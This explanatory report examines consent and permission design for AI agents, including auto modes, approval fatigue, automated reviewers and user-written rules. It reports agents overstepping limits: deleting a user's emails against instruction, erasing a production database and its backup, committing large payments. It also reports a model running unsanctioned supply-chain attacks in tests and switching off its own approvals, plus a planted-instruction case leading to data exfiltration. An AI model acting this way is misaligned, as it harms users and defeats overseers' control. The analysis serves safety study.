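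Consumer agents are moving in the same direction as Claude Code. On 22 October 2026 Anthropic announced that, starting the following week, auto mode would be the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. People who use those apps for email and documents may find it harder than programmers do to check what the agent did. By contrast, Google still has users of its browser agent confirm critical steps.

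### What "Edit automatically" permits

The milder modes have less alarming names, but these can mislead. The version of Claude Code that runs inside the editor VS Code has a mode called "Edit automatically". Most people would take this to mean that the agent can change the text of their files without asking. The mode also lets the agent move files and delete files and folders within the folder the user is working in.

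A user who checked the documentation might still miss that this mode allows the agent to delete files. In September 2026, the summary table in Anthropic's guide listed four example commands for creating, moving and copying files, followed by "etc." The deletion commands appear in a longer list in the November edition, well below the summary. A user can recover any file she has saved to version control, but a deleted file that she never saved there may be gone for good. The agent must still ask before it deletes the whole working folder, which limits the damage. "Edit and delete automatically" would be a more accurate label.

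### How experienced users supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the best evidence so far on how people change their agent's autonomy over time. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts to when it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

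The figures cover only people who signed up since 19 September 2025, and the study came out the following February. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. The far end of the curve is therefore made up of very heavy users, who may have wanted more autonomy for the agent from the start. Anthropic adds that Manual was the default at the time, so part of the increase may just be people gradually finding the setting they preferred. It also warns that software is unusually easy to test and review, and that the pattern may differ in other kinds of work.

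### Learned trust or growing inattention

On the more favourable reading, users learn what the agent does well and sensibly stop checking those things. Data from Anthropic's own staff provide some support for this. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

The other explanation is that people get tired of checking. Six months after the autonomy study, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) was much more pessimistic about manual approval, describing it as often habitual. Anthropic had hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused the command about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their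 own projects and had little to lose, so real users may do better, but learned trust is hard to accept as the explanation for such a large drop within a single session.

The rise in interruptions doesn't necessarily mean that users correct the agent more often. A user in Manual mode can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, but with automatic approval she has to interrupt it. Suppose she refuses ten actions and interrupts the agent five times in her first 100 turns, then refuses none and interrupts it nine times in 100 turns a year later. She interrupts more, but her total corrections have fallen from 15 to nine. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with risk. In Anthropic's sample, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

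Better data could distinguish between the two readings. Anthropic could follow the same people over time and count their refusals and interruptions together. It could also check whether they choose a stricter mode for work that matters more, as people with well-founded trust would. A more direct test would be to plant harmless mistakes in volunteers' sessions and see whether experienced users catch more of them than beginners. The test should also record whether users catch them before the agent takes a step they can't undo.

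The change of default in August also created a natural experiment. If people grant autonomy because they have learned to trust the agent, beginners who now start in Auto should switch to Manual fairly often. If nearly all of them stay in Auto, the low figure for beginners in the earlier study probably reflected the old default more than caution. The comparison is imperfect because Auto has a safety check that full automatic approval lacked.

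### Pressure to choose the riskier mode

Consent has to be voluntary as well as informed. A Claude Code user can move from Auto to Manual by pressing two keys, so she isn't forced to stay in either mode. Refusing a product's terms of service means losing access to all of it, but even a user who refuses the dialog for Claude Code's most permissive mode loses only that mode, because she can restart the program in a safer one.

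But the product does push people toward auto mode. When a user in Manual mode gets a prompt about a command, one of the answers is "Yes, and switch to auto mode". She sees this offer repeatedly, always while waiting to get on with her work. The first offer just tells her about an alternative, but the thirtieth is closer to nagging, and if she accepts it, she may only want the prompts to stop. Anthropic handled a related case better. If people have saved a different default, it asks only once whether they want to change it, and keeps their setting if they decline.

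Cautious modes also make agents less useful. OpenAI argues that a team of agents can't stop every few minutes to wait for permission, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* similarly argues that users of cautious modes can't start a large task and walk away. This drawback doesn't make the choice involuntary, since a mode that asks about every step is bound to be slower. It would be different if a vendor reserved unrelated features, such as a better model, for people who accepted more autonomy. Price can have a similar effect. Until August, Claude Code users on individual and Team plans paid for the extra computing that Auto's safety check used. Anthropic was right to drop that charge, which gave these users a small financial reason to run the agent with no checks at all.

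Employers can apply stronger pressure than vendors. Garner Health, a healthcare company, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Employers can impose caution just as easily, because an administrator can remove auto mode altogether. An employee may still be free to change modes, but if her colleagues leave agents running overnight and her manager expects the same output from her, she can't easily go back to approving every command. In that case the employer has accepted the risk. Her click is weak evidence that she agrees, and it would be unfair to treat the choice as hers.

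### When an update changes an old setting

An update can also change the mode people have settled on. On 14 August, Anthropic began starting new Claude Code sessions in Auto on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In September, people on Enterprise plans and those who paid by usage still started in Manual. By November, anyone running a recent enough version in a terminal or VS Code started in Auto unless their settings specified another mode.

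Anthropic announced the change publicly and shows a notice the first time it applies, though in a terminal the notice appears once, at the top of the session. People who had saved a preference for another mode kept it. Users who had looked at Manual, liked it and left it alone have the best complaint. Their settings files looked the same as those of people who had never thought about the setting, so Anthropic moved both groups to Auto. If keeping a default counts as consent, these users had consented to Manual, and Anthropic replaced it without asking them.

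A mode can also change while its name stays the same. Anthropic has lengthened the list of actions that Auto blocks several times, for example to cover some attempts to read a computer's own credentials. Changes like these make users safer and need no new consent. But a vendor could also shorten the list, and a better model can do more under an unchanged list. Someone who accepted the dialog for the most permissive mode in March won't see it again in November, even if the agent can do much more by then. A reasonable rule would let vendors tighten a setting freely but require them to ask users before loosening it, and to keep the old behaviour for anyone who doesn't answer.

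### Who should decide the default

An agent has to start in some mode, so vendors choose for people who never change the setting. A well-chosen default may protect these people better than any warning. But a very strict default can backfire. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, frequent approval prompts lead people to stop paying attention, and some turn off the checks. In the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the most permissive mode. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were moving toward that most permissive mode.

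Anthropic also has some evidence that Auto is safer than Manual in practice. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a live database, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the Auto sessions. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model did the grading, users had picked their own modes, and the figures don't measure how often sessions of either kind go wrong overall.

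The main objection is that the company decides how much risk to take, but users lose their files if something goes wrong. Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, so a developer can't present it as an inevitable result of better models. Anthropic once called asking before every edit and command "a safe default", but now cites its own research as grounds for abandoning it. Anthropic may well be right, but it also says that Auto lets Claude work for longer, which benefits a company that sells access to Claude. It ran or paid for all the research behind the change, although it brought in outside firms for some of the tests.

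Vendors don't have to give everyone the same default. Anthropic keeps Manual as the starting mode for organizations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, so it already accepts that some users' data needs more care. It also advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though Auto is the default for many who make such changes. Codex instead limits what the agent can reach. This works whether or not anyone is paying attention, but the agent can still do damage inside the folder it can reach.

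Vendors can also make a default more ethical by telling people what it is for. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* counts this disclosure among the features that affect a default's legitimacy. Anthropic did this reasonably well in August, when it listed faster work alongside safety as a reason for the change. But it gave those reasons in a long blog post, and the people most affected by a default are the least likely to read it.

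## Whether approving a task covers what the agent does later

An autonomy setting determines when an agent has to ask for permission, but not what its user agreed to when she gave it a task. Someone who leaves Claude Code in Auto mode hasn't agreed to every action the classifier lets through, any more than someone who leaves a cleaner alone in her house has agreed to let him read her letters.

### Three accounts of scope

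Suppose a user tells an agent, "Book me a trip to Lisbon for under $1,500 and clear out my old mail." The agent buys a non-refundable ticket for $900. It permanently deletes a mail folder called "Taxes", which she hasn't opened for three years. It also accepts the airline's terms and opens an account in her name, because members pay less. She approved the task without mentioning any of these steps.

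*The Scope of Consent* (Dougherty, 2021) considers three accounts of what determines the scope of a person's consent. On the mental account, an action is within the scope of her consent only if she intends to permit it. The argument is that control over whether she consents is worth little without control over what she consents to. On the successful communication account, the other party must also correctly understand from her words or behaviour that she means to permit the action. This account comes closest to basing scope on her words, although it depends on what she managed to communicate rather than their dictionary meaning.

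Dougherty defends a third account, based on evidence. An action is within the scope of a person's consent if the evidence available to the other party sufficiently supports the view that she meant her consent to apply to it. Any further evidence the other party has a duty to gather must support this too. The evidence can include conventions, past dealings and knowledge of her preferences. As Woodard explains in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, how much evidence is enough depends partly on how bad a misunderstanding would be, and the duty to gather more may only require asking her.

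| Does her approval cover it? | What she intended | What she got across | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable ticket | Yes, if she meant any ticket within the budget | Yes, if the agent correctly understood that | Probably, unless her calendar marks the trip as tentative |
| Deleting the tax folder | No, if she was thinking of newsletters | No | No: the name is a warning and the loss is permanent |
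| Opening an airline account | Probably not, if it never crossed her mind | Probably not | Doubtful, but stronger if the airline sells only to members |

The first two accounts are hard to apply to agents because people delegate tasks so that they don't have to think about the steps. If a user never thought about airline accounts, it is hard to say that she intended to let the agent open one. If we said she intended to allow whatever the booking needs, her consent would cover far too much.

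A user may also be mistaken about what she is approving. In Woodard's example, a host invites a guest to bring his dog, which she believes is a golden retriever but is actually a Labrador. It seems that the guest may still bring it, even though the host never intended to permit a Labrador. Now suppose a user tells her agent to delete everything in her archive, having forgotten that her tax records are there. Her words clearly cover the records. But the guest had no way of knowing which breed the host had in mind, whereas the agent can see the tax records before it deletes them. On Dougherty's account, this evidence helps determine what she consented to, so the agent should check with her first.

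The evidential account therefore suits delegated work best, though it is hard to apply. Woodard objects that it requires people to weigh conventions, history, personality and the burden of asking, and that they will disagree about which evidence is reasonable. A vendor reviewing a complaint could probably find some evidence in favour of almost any step its agent took.

Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, thinks Dougherty fails to separate whether someone has consented from the duty to check that they have. If a patient agrees to a biopsy in faltering English, the doctor should make sure he understood. On Dougherty's principle, the patient hasn't consented to the biopsy until the doctor has enough evidence that he meant to. Ichikawa finds it strange that, if the doctor gets this evidence by learning more about how the patient speaks, the consent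 comes into existence without the patient doing anything.

I think the disagreement matters less for what an agent should do than for how a vendor should count mistakes.

If the agent buys the non-refundable ticket without checking and the user is happy with it, Ichikawa would say the agent acted carelessly but within her consent. Under Dougherty's principle, she may not have consented to the purchase at all. On either view, the agent should have asked. A vendor that counts only complaints will miss cases where its agent didn't ask and happened to guess right.

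### Surgeons and human agents

The Minnesota Supreme Court considered a similar question about surgery in *Mohr v. Williams* (1905). Anna Mohr had agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was under anaesthetic, the surgeon found that her left ear was in worse condition and operated on that one instead. He operated skilfully, but the court held that he needed her consent and that operating without it could be battery. It allowed an exception for a surgeon who discovers, during an operation, an unexpected condition that would endanger the patient's life or health if left untreated.

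Later courts gave surgeons more discretion. In *Kennedy v. Parrott* (1956), a surgeon removing a woman's appendix found cysts on an ovary and punctured them. The North Carolina Supreme Court ruled for him, reasoning that nobody can fully diagnose an internal condition before the operation, so consent to a major internal operation is usually general. The surgeon may treat other disease in the area of the incision if sound practice requires it, the patient can't decide at the time, and nobody authorized to decide for her is immediately available.

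The mail folder is like Mohr's left ear, since the agent found something else that seemed to need attention and dealt with it. But an agent has less excuse than either surgeon. Their patients were unconscious, and waiting would have meant a second operation. An agent can usually message its user, and old mail can wait until she answers.

Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, is more permissive. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an agent has actual authority to do what the principal, the person they act for, states or implies through words and conduct. That authority also covers acts "necessary or incidental" to achieving the principal's objectives. Its scope depends on what the agent reasonably understands when deciding how to act. A human assistant asked to book a trip may therefore pay the fare and enter the traveller's passport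 number without asking about each step. If he reads an email saying that her meeting in Lisbon has been cancelled, he can no longer reasonably believe that she wants the ticket.

This is close to Dougherty's evidential account, and it works reasonably well for judging software from outside, since we can ask what a sensible assistant with the same information would have believed. But the *Restatement*'s commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of its user, not an agent in the legal sense. (Whether the user is liable for what the program does is a separate question.) The law also assumes someone who owes the principal loyalty and can lose his job or have to pay damages if he oversteps. In ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?*, the security specialist Marcus Tommy points out that habit, training and the job itself limit what a person with too much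 access will do, and that an AI agent has none of these limits.

### Three reported cases

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her main inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to." It deleted more than 200 emails. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which she ordered it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

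Yue's instruction was clear, so the deletions were outside her consent on all three accounts. She was not careless either, since the agent had worked well for weeks on a less important test inbox. LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports that the failure happened during compaction, when an agent condenses its earlier conversation to free up space. Compaction can drop an instruction, which removes any limit that existed only in that instruction.

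Jer Crane of the software company PocketOS reported that a Cursor coding agent, running one of Anthropic's Claude models, deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Overeager Coding Agents* that the agent was working on a migration and also erased a backup stored on the same volume, and they cite Crane's account that it did this without asking anyone to confirm. No reasonable engineer would infer permission to destroy the live database and its backup from a migration task, though the agent may have had some basis for treating deletion as part of the job, since migrations can involve deleting data.

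The third case is less clear-cut. An agent reportedly committed its user to paying CHF 24,000 for a speaking slot at Davos. If he had asked it only to find out what was available, the agent plainly overreached. If he had told it to get him a slot, a payment was foreseeable, but most people would expect to approve a sum that large first, and a human assistant would know that without a written spending limit.

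### How often agents overreach

To measure overreach, researchers have to decide what falls outside a request. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, counts an outcome as unintended if the user didn't ask for it, a careful agent could have done the job without it, and it violates a normal expectation about safety or context. The outcome must also come from a plausible misreading or an excessive use of the agent's control. Harmless choices about how to do the work don't count. Like Dougherty's criteria, these depend on what a reasonable reading of the request supports.

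Qu and colleagues tested harmless requests that an agent could complete without overstepping. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and the only copy of some production passwords. Three of the four products they compared deleted the passwords. Across 500 such scenarios and about 7,500 runs, the choice of product affected how often agents overstepped more than the choice of model did. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code overstepped in 27.7% of runs and OpenHands, which asks before it continues, in 1.1%. OpenHands also completed slightly more of its tasks, not counting runs that timed out.

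The researchers had disabled the products' permission checks, so these rates don't describe Claude Code's Auto mode. The rates may also be somewhat high, because a person who re-examined 50 runs found that about a quarter of those the automatic scoring had flagged were acceptable.

Stating the limits reduced overstepping, but not reliably. On 76 hand-picked scenarios, Claude Code with the model GLM-4.6 overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the request said nothing about scope, and in none when the request included a paragraph on what the user consented to. When the researchers also varied the wording, files and other features at random, the paragraph reduced overstepping by only 2.6 percentage points.

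More capable models don't necessarily break rules more often. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell and Harley, 2026) uses 30 security tasks that an agent can complete only by breaking the stated rules, so it should stop and report that it can't finish. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10 points higher than Sonnet 4.6 when there were no rules, and it followed the rules at a rate 35.6 points higher when there were.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found the opposite pattern among OpenAI's models. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave the models simulated hacking exercises with a specified target. In these exercises, earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. The researchers looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code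 in software that others rely on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra carried one out in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios that had most often produced attacks and added a line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Unsanctioned actions against outside targets fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. It always got an automated reply telling it to proceed using its best judgement, so no person had considered the request or consented to it. Astra treated the reply as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated.

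The 29.2% comes from tests in which AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such attacks, and other AI models simulated all the tools. It is therefore not an estimate of how often Astra oversteps when it books a flight. Souly and colleagues think that some of the behaviour may have occurred because Astra recognized the simulation, though they still find it concerning. Some runs also ended before an attack was complete, so longer tests might have produced a higher rate.

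OpenAI reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI's own simulation produced 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600, compared with 73 for Sol. These results could be consistent with the attempted attacks, because Astra may overstep less on ordinary work but more when a difficult goal seems out of reach by permitted means. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which may behave differently.

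Access can also be mistaken for permission. OpenAI describes an AISI evaluation in which agents had live internet access so that they could download tools. The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. AISI meant them to attack only the simulated networks, but with internet access they were able to reach much more. Similarly, a user who connects her inbox so that an agent can find a booking code makes it able to read all her mail, even though she only wants it to find one message.

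### Sub-agents and changes of plan

One approval can also set several agents to work. An agent may hand parts of the job to other agents, called sub-agents, and give them its own version of the user's request. If it gives both the flight and hotel sub-agents the user's full $1,500 budget, they could spend $3,000 in total while each follows its instructions. A sub-agent clearing out a user's email might never receive her request to keep every message her accountant sent.

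A philosophical entry also called *The Scope of Consent* notes that a person who lets one guest into her home doesn't thereby let in another. Similarly, under the *Restatement*, a human agent needs authority to appoint a subagent and stays responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. An AI subagent that runs inside the same product, with the same data and limits, is arguably just part of the tool the user chose. That is much harder to argue for an agent run by another company, which may keep the user's data under terms she has never seen. Jenkins and colleagues add that a person supervising the work may see only the final output, even if the important event happened earlier in a delegated subtask.

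An agent can combine its permissions to do something nobody approved. ITPro gives the example of an agent allowed to read customer records in one system and write to a marketing platform. The business has authorized both, but moving a customer's data between the two systems is a new use that the customer hasn't agreed to.

Changes of plan extend an approval more gradually. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a trip, but the hotel is full, so the agent looks for a flat. The cheapest flat is on a site that requires identification, so the agent finds a scan of her passport in her email and uploads it. Each step is a reasonable response to the one before, but she might well have refused at the start if she had known the agent would send her passport to a stranger. The agent should compare each new step with her original request, and ask again if a change brings in a new recipient, a higher cost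 or an effect she can't undo. It needn't ask about every step. Maurice Sikkink of the software company Stormly told ITPro that a consent pop-up for each one would make agents almost pointless.

### What a bounded mandate can fix

A bounded mandate is an approval with explicit limits on what the agent may spend, whom it may deal with, how long it may act and which irreversible steps it may take. For the Lisbon trip, the user could cap total spending at $1,500, restrict payments to airlines and hotels, and forbid permanent deletion and any booking made after Friday. She would then depend much less on how the agent interprets "old mail", because she could recover wrongly deleted messages from the trash.

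Such limits work best when something other than the model enforces them. A payment card with a $1,500 limit will decline a $3,000 booking even if the agent has misunderstood the budget, and it also caps the combined spending of two sub-agents that each have a budget. Yue had set a good limit, but only in words. A limit also doesn't really bind an agent that can change it. In one of the cases that OpenAI's simulation flagged, Astra scheduled an automation after enabling every available action and switching off approval for each one.

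Each kind of limit also has gaps. A card limit wouldn't stop an agent from promising CHF 24,000 in an email, so a budget has to cover commitments as well as payments. A list of approved recipients doesn't control what the agent tells them. An expiry date helps only if access ends, and ITPro warns that an agent's credentials can remain valid for hours after someone revokes its permission. Reversibility can be hard to judge in advance, since many hotel bookings are free to cancel only until a deadline that the agent may not notice.

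The agent can also stay within the mandate without doing what the user wants. A $900 ticket for the wrong week meets every condition she set. She could add a condition about dates, then others about airports and luggage, but eventually she would have done most of the planning herself. It makes more sense to use the mandate to guard against losses she couldn't easily recover from, and to accept that the agent will sometimes book a bad flight.

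## Approving each action, or setting rules in advance

A mandate like the one for the Lisbon trip rules out the worst losses, but an agent takes many smaller steps within the mandate's limits, and someone or something has to decide which of them go ahead. The user can approve or refuse each action as it comes up, or a second AI model can review the actions for her. She can also set standing rules that allow a whole kind of action, forbid it or require her approval each time. Many products combine these methods.

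### What each arrangement asks of the user

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 research proposals for user-controlled permissions with five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. They argue that no single policy suits everyone. For example, a vendor might stop its agent from sending passport details to anyone except a recognized airline. That rule would frustrate a user who books through a small specialist agency, and it wouldn't protect a user who never wants her passport details sent.

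Three aims recur in the proposals: little work for the user, rules with a precise formal meaning, and predictable enforcement that doesn't rely on a model's judgement. None of the 21 proposals achieves all three. For example, rules in plain English are easy to write, but a model usually has to interpret them and may get them wrong. Five proposals require no input from the user and predict her policy from her request and its context. This saves her the most effort, but she hasn't given permission just because a system predicts that she would.

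The commercial agents tended either to prompt the user constantly or to rely on review by a model that users could barely see or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode offered no way to approve anything in advance. In the Claude chatbot, Michael and Roesner chose the setting "Needs approval" for creating email drafts, but Claude sometimes created a draft without asking. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. An unwanted draft does little harm, but a user who picks that setting has asked to make the decision herself. Codex's auto-review didn't raise this problem, since users had to turn it on.

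Withdrawing permission could also be difficult. If a user let Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, delete files in a folder, the session still had that permission whenever she reopened it. Michael and Roesner found no way to revoke the permission within the app. Only six of the research proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Both companies may have changed their products since, and outsiders can't inspect how these agents apply permissions internally.

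### Approval fatigue and the 93% figure

Writers who warn of approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with too many prompts, often cite the statistic that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. The figure comes from Anthropic's engineering post on auto mode, which mentions it in passing and doesn't give the number of users or prompts it covers. In August 2026 Anthropic put the rate at 97%.

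Even careful reviewers may approve almost every request, since Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If three requests in every 100 deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests, but so would someone who refused three at random and caught almost none of the bad ones. To tell the two reviewers apart, we need to know how often people refuse the requests they should refuse.

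Anthropic tested for fatigue by planting dangerous commands among the prompts, and testers refused fewer of them as prompts accumulated. Overall, they refused only 13.6%. This experiment is much better evidence of fatigue than the 93% figure, though the testers had little to lose. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual prompts. People may well read plans more carefully, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, and rejecting one is a normal way to ask for changes.

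*Let the Agent Do It* draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Of those surveyed, 73.0% said they fully understood how their agents behave. But only 47.7% of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions said they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

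These answers are consistent, because many practitioners learn what an agent did by looking at its work afterwards. Almost three quarters said they reviewed its changes by hand. But what they learn after approving an action can't have informed the approval. The interviewees were also less confident than the survey respondents, and almost half described their understanding as partial or absent.

Some of the skimming may be sensible. In the survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. Someone who really did this could approve nearly everything and still catch the serious cases. Anthropic's testers caught very few, and the survey can't establish whether practitioners do better, because it relies on volunteers' accounts of their own behavior.

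*Let the Agent Do It* also warns vendors against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since a person may keep clicking "allow" because she is tired or has a deadline. Refusals can be just as hard to interpret. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The new approach may have been acceptable, but the interviewee couldn't tell whether it respected the earlier refusals. A user who refuses to let an agent open her password file probably doesn't want it to get the password some other way either, but an ordinary "deny" button doesn't let her say so.

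### Letting a model review the actions

Automated review removes most of these prompts. At launch, administrators had to approve Anthropic's auto mode before their teams could use it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. Within months it was the default on several plans.

The reviewing model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. In the tests Anthropic published with its engineering post, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In all 52 cases, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test excludes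 overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the project's recorded history. The reviewer treats her request as permission for that step. Philosophers and courts also struggle with the question of how far consent extends.

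How much these errors matter depends on who would otherwise review the actions. Anthropic calls the switch to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. But in the later experiment, the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the planted commands, far more than the human testers did. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands it let through, so asking them to check everything it allowed would have added very little protection.

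A user who knowingly turns on automated review authorizes a way of making decisions, and she can do so without seeing each decision. Her consent is reasonably well informed if she knows roughly what the reviewer misses. That is much harder to say of a user who chose "Needs approval" and wasn't told that a model made the decision instead.

### An experiment with user-written rules

Standing rules seem to avoid the weaknesses of both prompts and model review, because the user makes the decision herself before fatigue sets in, and software applies it every time. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether such rules protect ordinary users better.

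The 113 participants lived in the United States and didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach: phoning the airport, adding $12 travel insurance, permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions, posting publicly about the trip, buying a $25 lounge pass and reading private messages. Everyone saw the same plain descriptions.

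One group decided whether to allow each action. For the second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

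| | Approves every action (34 people) | Model reviews first (44 people) | Sets own rules (35 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |
| Overreach that ran without a prompt | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Average time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

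After statistical adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the model-review group (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. On average, each person with rules let through about 1.4 more cases of overreach than a person who approved every action.

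Rules also didn't provide two benefits that Yan had predicted before collecting the data. They didn't reliably save time when the time spent writing them was counted, and they didn't produce outcomes closer to people's earlier preferences than automated review did. A longer trial might show a time saving, since people write the rules once and avoid more prompts the longer they use them. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so feeling in control was a poor indicator of how much overreach they had stopped.

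### Why the rules gave less protection

Participants mostly postponed the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Because of the "ask" rules, they were prompted about 199 of the group's 245 cases of overreach, and they approved 133 (two thirds) of these. In total, 148 overreach actions went ahead, including those 133.

People with rules blocked less overreach because they approved prompts more often. Choosing "ask" doesn't by itself explain the result, since the other two groups also received a prompt for every case of overreach. If people with rules had approved prompts at the same rate as those who reviewed every action, they would have blocked about 61% of overreach, almost exactly the share that group blocked.

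The comparison of how much overreach each group blocked followed a plan registered in advance, but Yan classes the analyses of approvals, rule choices and decision paths as exploratory. The approval rates may also mislead, because people with rules saw a prompt only if their rule was "ask". The rates therefore leave out the most cautious people, who had chosen "never", and describe a more permissive group.

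That can't be the whole explanation, though. For spending, 31 of the 35 people chose "ask", and 19 of those 31 approved the travel insurance. Even if the other four would all have refused it, 54% of the group would have approved, compared with 35% of those who decided on every action. Perhaps people who had set rules felt they had already done the careful part, but the study can't test this.

The groups also weren't fully randomized, because Yan added 19 people to the rules group later. Without them the gaps were slightly larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points. A more serious limitation is that nobody's real money or messages were at risk.

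It is also unclear whether these approvals were failures. A person who reads "Add $12 travel insurance" and clicks "allow" has arguably consented to it, even if she never asked for insurance. All 31 people who saw a prompt to phone the airport approved it, which seems harmless. Approvals that contradicted participants' earlier answers are more troubling. Before the task, Yan had asked everyone about similar situations. Participants later approved 24 of the 56 prompts for overreach of a kind they had said the assistant should never do. Some may have sensibly changed their minds, but a vendor shouldn't assume that the later click is the more considered answer.

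"Ask" is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know what will come up. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the airport ride as well as the lounge pass. Both actions involving access to private information were overreach, so a "never" rule there would have blocked nothing else, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". They couldn't have known that both actions would be overreach, but a vendor could show users examples of what each rule would block before they choose.

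Narrower rules might also help. Yan suggests that after a user repeatedly approves messages to one person, the system could offer a rule covering only that recipient. This fits the warning in *Let the Agent Do It* as long as the user confirms the rule, rather than the system inferring it from past clicks. Rules that people write just to stop the prompts can be very broad. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to pre-approve shell commands, and nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. Programmers tired of interruptions therefore used rules to loosen control, while Yan's participants mostly used them to put off deciding.

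Even a firm "never" works only if the software can recognize the forbidden action. Yan built a program that uses a language model to sort real tools into categories by their names and descriptions. In a simulation of "never" rules, the rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sorting errors didn't affect the experiment, because Yan had assigned its 18 actions to categories by hand.

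### When a harmless step completes a forbidden result

Another weakness of both prompts and rules is that they usually check one action at a time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. A note from a vendor contains planted instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

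The request looks fine because the user has approved the recipient and the file has an ordinary name. A standing rule allowing messages to the auditor would also let it through. Only someone who connects the file with the earlier copying step and the original instruction would notice the problem. Hossain and colleagues note that the action an agent takes can also differ from the one its user approved.

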